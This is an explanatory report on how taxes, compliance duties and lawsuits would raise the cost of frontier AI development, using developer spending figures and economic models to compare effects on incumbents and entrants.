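# Raising the cost of frontier AI development through taxes, compliance duties and lawsuits, and the effect on competition between developers

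## Why would anyone want to make frontier AI development more expensive?

Frontier AI development means building general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies lead it, and the largest spend billions of dollars a year on it. Some people who fear what the next models could do propose making this work more expensive, because they expect companies would then do less of it or do it later. They would use taxes on AI or on the large technology companies behind it, legal duties that require staff and lawyers to fulfil, and lawsuits over copyright or harm. Governments and courts already use versions of all three, mostly for reasons unrelated to slowing AI. Any such cost also affects who can afford to compete, and it may affect established companies and newcomers differently.

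### What a frontier developer pays for

The largest expense is compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers pay for it mostly by renting or buying chips and data centres. R&D compute is used for research and training, and inference compute runs the finished models for customers.

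Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has split the spending of three companies along these lines. It estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D compute, $2.7 billion to inference, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. These figures are based on press reports and are somewhat speculative. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent 45% of its total on R&D compute and 15% on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent 59% on R&D compute and 23% on staff in the first half of that year.

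Spending has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. A chart in the trade magazine R&D World puts the company's R&D budget for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, above those of Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer. Anthropic's staff is small by the standards of a drug company. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

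OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. More than half of the 2025 sum went to Microsoft, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Revenue from customers does not cover this spending. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

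Developers also commit money well before they spend it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity in the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, and must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

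Data is the input with the least visible price. Developers collect much of it from the web without paying, license some, hire people to write or label some, and generate some with their own models. Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't list data separately. Some spending on data is counted as compute, because R&D compute includes the machine time used to produce synthetic data.

People who talk about the cost of training a frontier model often mean only the long final training run, which is a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. For these two companies, they took total spending from listing documents, estimated the FLOP behind each released model, and converted it into dollars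 at market prices for chip time. The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data, and models that were never released.

The "about a tenth" figure comes from one company in one year, with some support from two others. It measures the final run's share of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Still, a tax that counted only final runs would have missed most of the research spending at all three companies.

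### Incumbents and entrants

An incumbent here is a developer established at the frontier, or a large technology company that owns the computing power, data or customers that frontier work needs. An entrant is a company trying to start frontier development or catch up.

Five developers clearly belong among the incumbents in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million, and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

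The companies that own the data centres are incumbents too. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. TrendForce adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and forecasts $957 billion for the nine (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Much of this money has little to do with frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a tax on every data centre would affect many users who are not building frontier models.

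Chinese entrants include MiniMax, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Of all entrants, MiniMax and Z.ai disclose the most about their finances. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Revenue covered about 17% of MiniMax's expenses and 9% of Z.ai's in the periods they reported. Incumbents lose money too, but they can raise far more. Anthropic raised over $100 billion when it listed in November, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

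The gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in money. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in October 2026 it matched the scores on cyber skills tests that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. One likely reason is that a follower can skip experiments whose results the leaders have already revealed, either by publishing them or by releasing a model that works. A company that copies in this way should put a larger share of its R&D compute into final training runs. In Denain and Wu's data, MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

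### The argument from price

The case for slowing AI by raising its cost rests on the economic principle that people do less of something when it becomes more expensive. A developer decides how many experiments to run, and how large a model to train, by weighing the expected gain against the cost. If each experiment costs more, the least promising ones are no longer worth running. Running fewer experiments should slow the discovery of better training methods, and smaller training runs should mean weaker models at any given date. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive later.

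Most proponents want only to delay frontier AI development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace counts as slowing both a general fall in the speed of progress, such as a decline in funding would cause, and a shift of effort away from the riskier kinds of work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the choice of policy tools, names three situations in which a government might want the extra time: evidence of catastrophic risk might emerge, AI might cause mass unemployment, or AI systems might begin to improve AI research so quickly that society could not adapt. The essay leaves open whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but argues for having the tools ready in case it is.

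Some proponents claim that the argument holds even if only one major power acts. If the United States alone raised the cost of frontier research, American developers would slow down. The world's progress would slow too, unless developers elsewhere sped up by more than the Americans had lost, which would take an unusually strong reaction. The claim depends on which country acts, since all five developers in Epoch AI's comparison belong to American companies, and a similar measure in a country without a leading developer would do much less. It also assumes that the work does not move abroad. The claim is stronger if followers mostly copy the leader, because a slower leader gives them less to copy. The essay on policy tools is more cautious, and treats unilateral American action as something that might become possible if the lead over China widens.

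The textbook rule holds when other things stay equal, and in AI they have not. Anthropic's compute bill more than quadrupled in a year because the company expected the spending to pay off. OpenAI has kept spending even though it expects to burn about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had earlier forecast. Under a modest tax, companies like these would probably still expand their research, but more slowly, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Investors will not fund unlimited spending, though. Dina reports that OpenAI has had to give them more time to complete a $20 billion funding round.

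Medical research is a closer parallel to frontier AI than stalled technologies such as fusion power and spaceflight, which supporters of raising costs sometimes cite. Ethics boards and drug regulators add cost and delay to medical research that private companies fund. Governments paid for most of the work on fusion and spaceflight and then cut the budgets. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so a government has little funding to withdraw and would have to raise developers' costs instead.

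A tax or legal duty applies to every developer in a country at the same time, so no company has to slow down first. In 2026 the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed a letter about deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the letter implies that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company will not slow down alone. Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at that.

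A government could also set a hard limit on compute. The essay on policy tools recommends limits where harm would come suddenly past some level of capability, and taxes where harm grows smoothly. A limit gives more certainty about how much research happens, while a tax gives more about what the policy costs the industry. A tax also lets companies continue the work they value most, which is an advantage unless that work is the most dangerous.

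### Four motives for the same measure

Suppose a government charges developers for each unit of compute they use. If it wants revenue, it will keep the charge low enough that developers go on buying compute. If it wants to slow development, it will set the charge high enough to reduce purchases and accept the lost revenue. If it wants to price a harm, it will try to match the charge to the damage each unit does to other people, and accept whatever amount of development is still worthwhile. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. If the goal is compensation, the money has to reach the people who suffered the loss, and the right amount depends on their loss, not on the pace of AI.

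Few actual measures have slowing AI development as their stated purpose. The essay on policy tools, however, proposes a tax and a cap on R&D compute to slow the growth of capabilities, and a tax on the use of the most capable models to slow the loss of jobs. It justifies both taxes as ways to make developers pay for risks they impose on others, and mentions revenue as a side benefit. Several European countries levy digital services taxes on large online companies to raise revenue. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, is meant to protect people's rights over their personal data. It fits none of the four motives exactly, but it comes closest to pricing a harm, since companies have to bear the cost of avoiding one.

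Authors and artists who sue AI developers mostly want compensation, and many also want a say in whether companies may train on their work. Some people worried about catastrophe have proposed funding these suits because a defeat in court would burden developers, whatever the plaintiffs' aims. Others who share that worry object that the suits are slow and poorly targeted at the danger. A settlement that pays royalties could also meet the plaintiffs' demand for compensation without addressing the worry about catastrophe, since the developer could still train a more powerful model.

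### Three families of instruments

| Instrument | Who pays | When | Can the developer predict the amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | The company that the law names: a developer, a data-centre owner or a large platform | At regular intervals, as the company buys compute, earns revenue or serves customers | Largely. The law sets the rate, and the total follows the company's own activity |
| Compliance duties | The developer, to its own staff, lawyers and auditors, plus fines if it breaks the rules | Before a release and for as long as the duty applies | Partly. It can budget for staff, but less easily for delay or for a regulator's reading of the law |
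| Lawsuits | The developer, to its lawyers, and to the plaintiffs if it loses or settles | Legal fees from the start, damages often years later | Hardly. A case can end in dismissal or in a very large award |

These policies overlap. The essay on policy tools points out that liability for harm can work like a tax that falls on different people, and that a licence with strict enough safety conditions can work like a cap on training.

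The company in the second column also does not always bear the cost. Economists use the term tax incidence for who bears a tax after prices, wages and profits have adjusted. If a government taxes a data centre that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents, Microsoft pays the tax but may recover some or all of it by raising OpenAI's rent.

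## How can the same measure help one developer and hurt another?

Three imaginary developers have yearly budgets of $20 billion, $500 million and $50 million, and each spends 70% of its budget on compute. These figures are illustrative, though the largest budget is close to what OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025. The table shows the share of each budget that each of four measures would take.

| Measure | $20 billion developer | $500 million developer | $50 million developer |
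|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty costing $20 million a year | 0.1% | 4% | 40% |
| 10% tax on compute | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Court loss of $1.5 billion | 7.5% | 3 times the budget | 30 times the budget |
| The same legal duty, with a threshold at $1 billion | 0.1% | Nothing | Nothing |

The large developer would prefer the duty, because the tax costs it $1.4 billion, 70 times as much as the duty. The small developer would prefer the tax, which costs it only $3.5 million. The two measures cost the same for a developer with a budget of about $286 million. The middle developer's budget is above that, so it also pays less under the duty, but it would still lose ground to the large developer, for which the duty is a negligible expense.

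These percentages cover only what each developer initially pays. A developer may recover some of the money from its customers, and it may gain customers if a rival shrinks or closes.

### Fixed and variable costs

The duty in the example is a fixed cost, since a developer pays the same $20 million whether it trains one model or ten. The compute tax is a variable cost, which grows with every hour of chip time. In standard economic theory, a company sets its price and output according to what one more unit would cost. A fixed cost doesn't affect that decision, but it can make the whole business unprofitable. It should therefore drive some developers out of the market and keep others from entering, while the rest set prices and output much as before. A variable cost should lead every developer to produce less.

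The theory assumes that a company can raise money for any profitable project. But a start-up with a fixed sum from its investors may have to take the $20 million out of its research budget.

Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back* describes a simulation in which tripling fixed compliance costs cut a start-up's operating margin from 13% to -7%, while a technology giant's margin fell only slightly. For its margin to fall that far, the simulated start-up must already have been spending 10% of its revenue on fixed compliance, and a start-up spending a smaller share would lose less. The article also reports that PerceptIn, a start-up that makes self-driving vehicles, budgeted $10,000 for the regulatory work on a pilot project in a European city but spent $200,000 after the city asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. This shows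 how badly a newcomer can underestimate compliance costs, although it is one company's account and concerns vehicles on public roads rather than frontier models.

Few legal duties have a purely fixed cost. A developer that must test each model before release pays more if it releases more models, and one that sells in 30 countries needs more lawyers than one that sells in two. The gap between 0.1% and 40% is therefore close to the largest that a duty of this size could produce.

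### Who ends up paying

To measure how much of a tax a landlord such as Microsoft recovers from its tenants, economists use the pass-through rate, which is the rise in price for each dollar of tax. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, set out the classic rules for a market with many competing sellers. It makes no difference whether the law sends the bill to the buyer or the seller, because the price adjusts. A tenant who owed the tax would simply offer that much less rent. The split depends on how strongly each side responds to price:

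pass-through rate = 1 / (1 + elasticity of demand / elasticity of supply)

An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that people want to buy or sell when the price changes by 1%. If sellers respond twice as strongly as buyers, buyers bear two thirds of a tax. The side that can more easily do without the deal bears less. Anthropic is in a weak position because it cannot cancel most of its contracts for computing capacity, although under a fixed-price contract the supplier would bear the tax until the contract expired.

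A company can pass a cost on to customers more easily when its rivals face the same cost. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the British competition authority, explains that a company in a perfectly competitive market cannot pass on a cost that its rivals do not share, because its customers would leave. The review found some evidence of this difference in real markets, but no clear estimate of its size. In the example, a compute tax would fall on all three developers, while a court loss would fall on only one. Damages for past conduct also don't raise the cost of answering the next customer's question, so the developer that lost would have little reason to raise its price even if it could.

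Companies sometimes raise prices by more than their costs rise. *Pass-through in a concentrated industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2017) studied 30 years of data on American cement and found that when fuel costs changed, makers changed their prices by more. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a theoretical market in which a developer licenses its AI model to another company, which adapts it for users. Under some conditions, a small government subsidy for using the model leads the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the company that was supposed to benefit pays more than before.

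Developers will find it harder to pass a tax on to customers who can switch to an untaxed model, such as an open-weight model from abroad. The tax would then come out of the developers' profits or research budgets, and the foreign developer would gain customers.

Developers and their business customers can have opposite interests in the price of compute. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), cheaper compute raises the profit of the company that supplies an AI model but may lower the profits of the companies that build products on it. A compute tax might do the reverse, although the paper covers subsidies, not taxes.

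### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how this works in a market with one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors. The small companies keep selling until one more unit would cost them as much as it earns. If a new rule raises that cost, they sell less and the market price goes up. The dominant company receives the higher price on everything it sells, so it gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

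At a given output of the dominant company, the price rise is

rise in the small companies' cost per extra unit / (1 + *D* / ((1 − *s*) × *F*))

where *D* is the elasticity of customers' demand, *F* is the elasticity of the small companies' supply, and *s* is the dominant company's share of the market. Suppose that *D* is 1, *F* is 2 and *s* is 50%. The price then rises by half of the small companies' extra cost. If a rule costs them $1 per unit, the dominant company gains as long as the rule costs it less than 50 cents per unit. If customers have good alternatives outside the market, *D* is large, the price barely moves, and the dominant company is left with the bill.

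Salop and Scheffman give the example of the *Pennington* case, in which a wage contract covered large and small American mining companies alike. According to an analysis they cite, the contract hurt the small companies more because they relied more on labour, while the dominant ones relied more on machinery. They also point out that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. Raising rivals' costs is cheaper than driving them out by selling at a loss. It also pays off at once and works even if the rivals survive.

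A fixed duty does not enter the formula, because it leaves the cost of one more unit unchanged. It can still help a large company by driving competitors out of the market. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) proved that a company can profit from higher fixed costs for everyone, even if its own costs rise as much as its rivals' or more. The result holds when each competitor's exit adds more to the remaining companies' profits than the previous exit did, which is true in most standard models of competition between a few companies.

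Suppose customers spend $144 billion a year, and each of *N* equal developers earns $144 billion divided by *N*² before fixed costs. (This formula comes from the Cournot model, a common textbook model in which companies choose how much to produce.) With four developers, each earns $9 billion. If fixed costs are $6 billion, each keeps $3 billion. A fifth would earn only $5.76 billion, so it stays out. If a rule then raises everyone's fixed costs to $9 billion, four developers can no longer make a profit, and one leaves. The remaining three each earn $16 billion and keep $7 billion, which is $4 billion more than before the rule, even though their fixed costs rose by $3 billion.

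A large developer gains from a fixed duty only if a rival leaves the market. A $20 million duty would drive out only a developer that was already within $20 million of giving up, and until one left, the large developer would pay the duty without gaining from it. Hviid and Olczak note that a company typically does not profit from a rise in variable costs if its own costs rise by at least as much as its rivals'. A large developer is therefore much less likely to gain an advantage from a uniform compute tax than from a fixed duty.

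### When companies compete by spending up front

The same textbook model predicts how many companies a market can hold. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, derives the result in a study of genetically modified crops. If each company must pay an entry cost that it can't get back, new ones arrive until their profits no longer cover it:

number of companies = √(market size / entry cost)

Quadrupling the entry cost halves the number of developers. Suppose each developer had to pay the $20 million duty once, on entry. If entry already costs $1 billion, the duty would reduce the number of developers by about 1%. If entry costs $50 million, the reduction would be about 15%. A duty therefore reduces the number of developers most in the cheaper parts of the industry and least at the frontier.

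Unlike in this simple version, a growing market often doesn't make room for more companies. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991) explains why, comparing twenty food and drink markets in six countries. In some industries, companies can win customers by spending more up front on advertising or research. When the market grows, each company spends more to capture it, and the rising cost of competing keeps out newcomers that would otherwise have entered. A few companies continue to hold much of the market, however large it becomes.

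In Sutton's account, once companies are in a spending race, the original cost of entry stops affecting how many of them the market can support, because research spending is so much larger. A modest legal duty should then make little difference to the number of frontier developers. A tax on R&D compute, however, could in principle make the industry less concentrated, because it raises the price of research. In Sheldon's version of the model, a higher research price delays the start of the race, which leaves more companies in business in some medium-sized markets.

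Sheldon expects strict approval rules for modified crops to reduce the number of companies developing them. Large companies with experience of similar rules have an advantage at first. That advantage fades as other companies learn, but the higher cost of entry has a lasting effect.

The evidence from other industries mostly favours Sutton. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found support for most of his predictions. But *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where unrecoverable costs were high relative to variable ones, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. A company that has already paid a cost it can't recover has a reason to stay, so a one-off licensing cost might keep existing small developers in the market while keeping new ones out. A yearly duty gives both a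 reason to leave.

Economists disagree about how well any of this describes AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds large economies of scale that may concentrate the market in future. *Old Moats for New Models* reaches a similar conclusion, on the grounds that incumbents control the other assets an AI business needs.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They compare GPT-5's training cost, perhaps $1 billion, with OpenAI's yearly revenue of more than $10 billion. This comparison leaves out most research spending, because final training runs are only a small part of it. In 2025, OpenAI spent more on R&D than it received in revenue. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier developers' losses to investment in growth.

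Their argument about followers is stronger. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 outperformed GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. They acknowledge that the $5 million excludes DeepSeek's research, but other developers can now repeat the work without paying for that research again. If following costs this little, a fixed duty is a bigger obstacle to followers. A duty of $20 million per model would cost nearly four times as much as V3's training run, while a 10% compute tax would add about $500,000.

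### Why an equal percentage may not be neutral

The 10% compute tax takes 7% from all three developers in the example, but it may still change their relative positions.

A tax on compute can affect developers differently depending on whether they own or rent their chips. RBB Economics explains that a company that owns both stages of production normally supplies itself at cost, while an outside customer pays a mark-up. Suppose an hour of chip time costs $2 to provide and rents for $3. A 10% tax on the value of compute would take 20 cents an hour from the owner and 30 cents from the tenant. A tax per hour or per FLOP would take the same amount from both. A tax on rental bills alone would not apply to owners, and a tax on new chips would not affect developers who had already bought theirs. These differences do not always favour incumbents, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent.

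The tax system can widen the gap. A profitable company can usually deduct a business tax from its taxable profit. If the large developer belongs to such a company and the profits tax is 21%, the deduction lowers the cost of the compute tax from 7% of its budget to about 5.5%. A loss-making developer has no profit to deduct the tax from. It may be able to carry the loss forward to a later year, but this is worth little if it closes before then.

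Developers also differ in how they are funded. A company with large profits from advertising or cloud services can pay the tax from those profits, while one that relies on investors' money will run out sooner. If the $500 million developer has a year's budget in the bank and no revenue, a 7% rise in costs brings its next fundraising forward by more than three weeks. Incumbents such as OpenAI also depend on outside investors, so the difference between self-financing companies and the rest doesn't simply follow company size.

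Investors care about uncertainty as well as the expected cost. Pindyck calculates in *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry* that risk can make the effective cost of entry far larger than the sum a company spends. A lawsuit that might end in a $1.5 billion loss adds that kind of risk. It could deter investors from funding a small developer years before any judgment, even though a company with $50 million could never pay the full sum.

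### What thresholds do

A threshold can reverse the advantage of size. In the example, a threshold of $1 billion puts the whole cost on the large developer and none on the two smaller ones. The smaller developers may even profit, because they can sell at the higher price that the large one now has to charge. The mechanism is the same as when an incumbent raises its rivals' costs, except that here the incumbent's own costs rise.

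A threshold can discourage developers just below it from growing. Suppose the 10% compute tax applies to all of a developer's compute once its budget passes $1 billion. A developer with a budget of $999 million pays nothing. One with $1.05 billion pays $73.5 million, which leaves it with less than if it had not grown. Its budget has to reach about $1.075 billion before growing is worthwhile. Economists call such a jump in tax a notch, and they expect companies to bunch just below it. If the tax applies only to spending above the threshold, the first extra dollar adds 7 cents of tax, so developers have much less reason to stay below it. A fixed duty that starts at a threshold always creates a notch, because the whole duty applies as soon as a company crosses it.

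Bunching should matter less in an industry that grows quickly. A developer whose budget quadruples in a year, as Anthropic's compute bill recently did, would grow from $1 billion to $1.075 billion in about three weeks. A slower-growing company might stay below the threshold for years. It might also sell itself to a larger rival that already complies, since a fixed duty costs the buyer little or nothing extra.

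A developer with a budget of $1.8 billion could also split into two companies with $900 million each. Lawmakers can prevent this by adding together the budgets of all companies under the same owner. Separate owners who share the work are harder to deal with, for example if one company partly trains a model and sells it to another that finishes the training.

The capability that developers can reach under a fixed FLOP threshold also rises over time. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach today's level of capability in two years for an eighth of the cost, and might stay under the threshold. That helps entrants, but people who want to slow dangerous capabilities would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring smaller developers under the rule.

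### Predictions that evidence could test

A rise in the leaders' market share after a new rule is weak evidence on its own that the rule helped them, because they might have grown anyway. A better test compares companies that the rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. Measuring several outcomes together also helps, because the theories predict different effects on prices, research and the number of companies.

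| Cost | What the theory predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed legal duty | Small developers leave or never start. The survivors gain customers and change their research little | Small developers survive at the same rate as before, or large ones cut their research as well |
| Compute tax at one rate | All developers buy less compute, and prices rise. Those that rent, lose money or need new investors lose some ground | Developers buy as much compute as before, or the self-financing owners lose the most ground |
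| Court loss for one developer | Its prices hardly change. If it has to cut back, rivals gain customers. Investors avoid small developers that face similar claims | It recovers the loss through higher prices, or small developers with similar exposure raise money as easily as before |
| Duty or tax with a threshold | Developers cluster just below the line, split up or sell to larger rivals. Exempt developers gain customers | Company sizes show no cluster below the line, and exempt developers gain nothing |

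## How would a tax on compute, training data or tokens work?

A government that wants to tax AI activity directly could tax the data that goes into a model, the compute that trains and runs it, or the tokens it processes. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, and averages about three quarters of a word in English.) The choice largely determines who pays. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue for American lawmakers, Ramzanali (2026) expects data taxes to fall on model makers, platforms and data brokers, and token taxes to fall on AI companies and the businesses that use their products.

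Four designs are detailed enough to compare. A 2023 proposal would tax training data to slow AI, and a June 2026 essay proposes taxing research compute for the same purpose. Two 2026 bills, by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Mark Kelly, would tax the use of AI to pay for jobs and help for workers. Neither bill is law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first.

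| Design | What it would tax | Rate | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 data tax | A model's parameters multiplied by its training data | $1 billion for a model like the original ChatGPT, in the proposal's example | Whoever trains the model |
| 2026 research compute tax | All the FLOP a company uses for research and training in a year | Rises with use, up to a hard cap. The essay proposes no figures | Developers above a threshold |
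| Casar bill | The value of tokens, or revenue from AI | 2% of the first or 3% of the second, whichever is more. Both rise with unemployment | Companies that develop large models or sell access to them |
| Kelly bill's usage tax | Data that AI generates, in units of 10 kilobytes | A price per unit | The largest technology companies |

### A tax on training data

The 2023 proposal came out of a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. Its authors wanted a tax that would be ruinous for large general models and trivial for small specialised ones. A flat fee per byte of data would not do that, because researchers in medical imaging and genomics also use very large datasets. The authors therefore multiplied the data by the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns:

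charge on a model = (*γ* × parameters × bytes of training data) − allowance

tax due = charge on the finished model − charge on the model it started from

*γ* is a price that depends on the type of data, and the allowance exempts small models because the charge cannot fall below zero. The authors' example sets *γ* so that ChatGPT, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, would owe $1 billion, about 200 times their estimate of the training run's cost. At the same *γ* and with no allowance, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents.

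If a developer uses each piece of data once, the number of operations in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. The proposal is therefore close to a tax on training compute, and a developer that doubles both its model's size and its training data pays four times as much.

The second line of the formula stops developers from reducing their tax by splitting one long run into several short ones. It also favours incumbents. A company that already owned the 45-terabyte model when the tax began would owe about $110 million for training it on another 5 terabytes, while a newcomer that trained the same model from scratch on all 50 terabytes would owe $1.1 billion. The paper concedes that existing developers would have a strong advantage, because a state could not tax their old models retroactively. A newcomer might get the same deduction by starting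 from an open-weight model, if the tax office accepted the record of how much data had been used to train it.

Developers would have to record the size and data of every model and keep the logs from their chips for at least a year. But it isn't obvious how to measure a dataset. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model behind the example, the web text was 45 terabytes before filtering and about 570 gigabytes afterwards. The tax would be about $13 million on the filtered text, instead of $1 billion on the unfiltered text. A developer could also train on the same data several times without paying more, since the formula counts only the size of the dataset.

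An early critic of the proposal contrasted it with a carbon tax. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense to tax them all at the same rate per litre of fuel. In AI, the critic argued, the first company to train a more capable generation of models creates most of the new danger, and companies that later train similar models add less. The critic suggested taxing only models close to the state of the art, such as those with at least 30% of the leading model's parameters, in proportion to how far they exceed that threshold. The critic also doubted that a tax was the right tool, because probably fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of reaching general AI first, and governments could require those few to get permission instead.

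The objection is strong if the main danger is that someone discovers how to build a system nobody can control. It is weaker for misuse, because each additional company offering a dangerous capability gives criminals another place to obtain or steal it. A tax on models near the state of the art would also leave followers untaxed for most of the time they spent catching up.

### Which unit of compute?

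Taxes on compute have better-known supporters. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes such taxes, names the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and quotes the Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson, who considers a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. Johnson is concerned with how fast companies replace workers rather than how fast frontier AI advances. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a robot tax and rejects compute taxes on economic grounds.

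A tax office could measure compute in dollars spent, hours of chip time or FLOP, and the choice affects who gains. Suppose an old chip rents for $1 an hour, and a new one rents for $2 but does three times as much work. A tax of 10 cents an hour adds 10 cents to each unit of work on the old chip and about 3 cents on the new one. A 10% tax on the rent adds 10 cents on the old chip and about 7 cents on the new one. Only a tax per FLOP adds the same amount on both. An hourly tax would therefore favour developers that can afford the newest chips. It would also fall more heavily on experiments than on final training runs, because experiments leave chips idle more of the time.

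FLOP are harder to check than bills or hours because an inspector needs the developer's logs. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to count low-precision arithmetic, which runs faster on chips than high-precision arithmetic. If both counted equally, developers would pay more tax when they used low-precision arithmetic to save money.

A tax on all compute would also fall on much work unrelated to research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. A 10% tax would have come to $680 million, including $270 million for compute used to serve customers. Companies that run AI for weather forecasts or fraud detection would also pay the tax.

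Some opponents want to rule out such taxes in advance. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for American state legislatures, would bar a state from taxing AI computing power, development or use in ways that it doesn't tax comparable technologies. It would bind only the states that adopt it, and Congress could still tax compute.

### A research tax with a cap above it

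Felipe Calero Forero's essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* aims at research alone. Developers find most of their better training methods in experiments, not in final training runs. Calero Forero therefore combines three limits:

- A hard cap on the R&D compute that each company may use in a year.
- A tax on R&D compute below that cap, which starts at a threshold and rises more and more steeply.
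- A separate cap on any single training run, so that a company cannot pour its whole allowance into one enormous model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer pays no tax on its first $1 billion of R&D compute a year, 10% on the next $4 billion and 30% on the next $5 billion, and that its R&D compute is capped at $10 billion. (The actual design counts FLOP, not dollars.) The $20 billion developer in the earlier example spends $14 billion on compute. If all of that is for research, it has to cut back to $10 billion and owes $1.9 billion in tax. The two smaller developers, with $350 million and $35 million of compute, owe nothing. If there were no cap and the 30% rate continued, the large developer could split its $14 billion into about $11.6 billion of compute and $2.4 billion of tax, so it would do more research and the state would collect more.

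The cap leaves the large developer with $2.1 billion that it cannot spend on R&D compute. The developer might instead hire more researchers, buy better data or serve more customers, and some of that spending would also speed up its progress.

Calero Forero admits in a footnote that limits on each company hold back only the leaders and let more followers catch up, which makes some kinds of risk worse. In the example, the middle developer could quadruple its research compute every year and reach the cap in about two and a half years. It would pay some tax on the way, but always at a lower average rate than the leader. This design favours entrants more clearly than any other discussed here.

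Progress also spreads between companies through published research and staff who change jobs, so a cap on each company may not slow the whole field. The essay suggests that a cap on the whole field might then be necessary. A government would have to divide that cap among companies. If it based shares on past use, the incumbents would keep their lead, and if it auctioned them, the companies with the most money would probably buy most of them.

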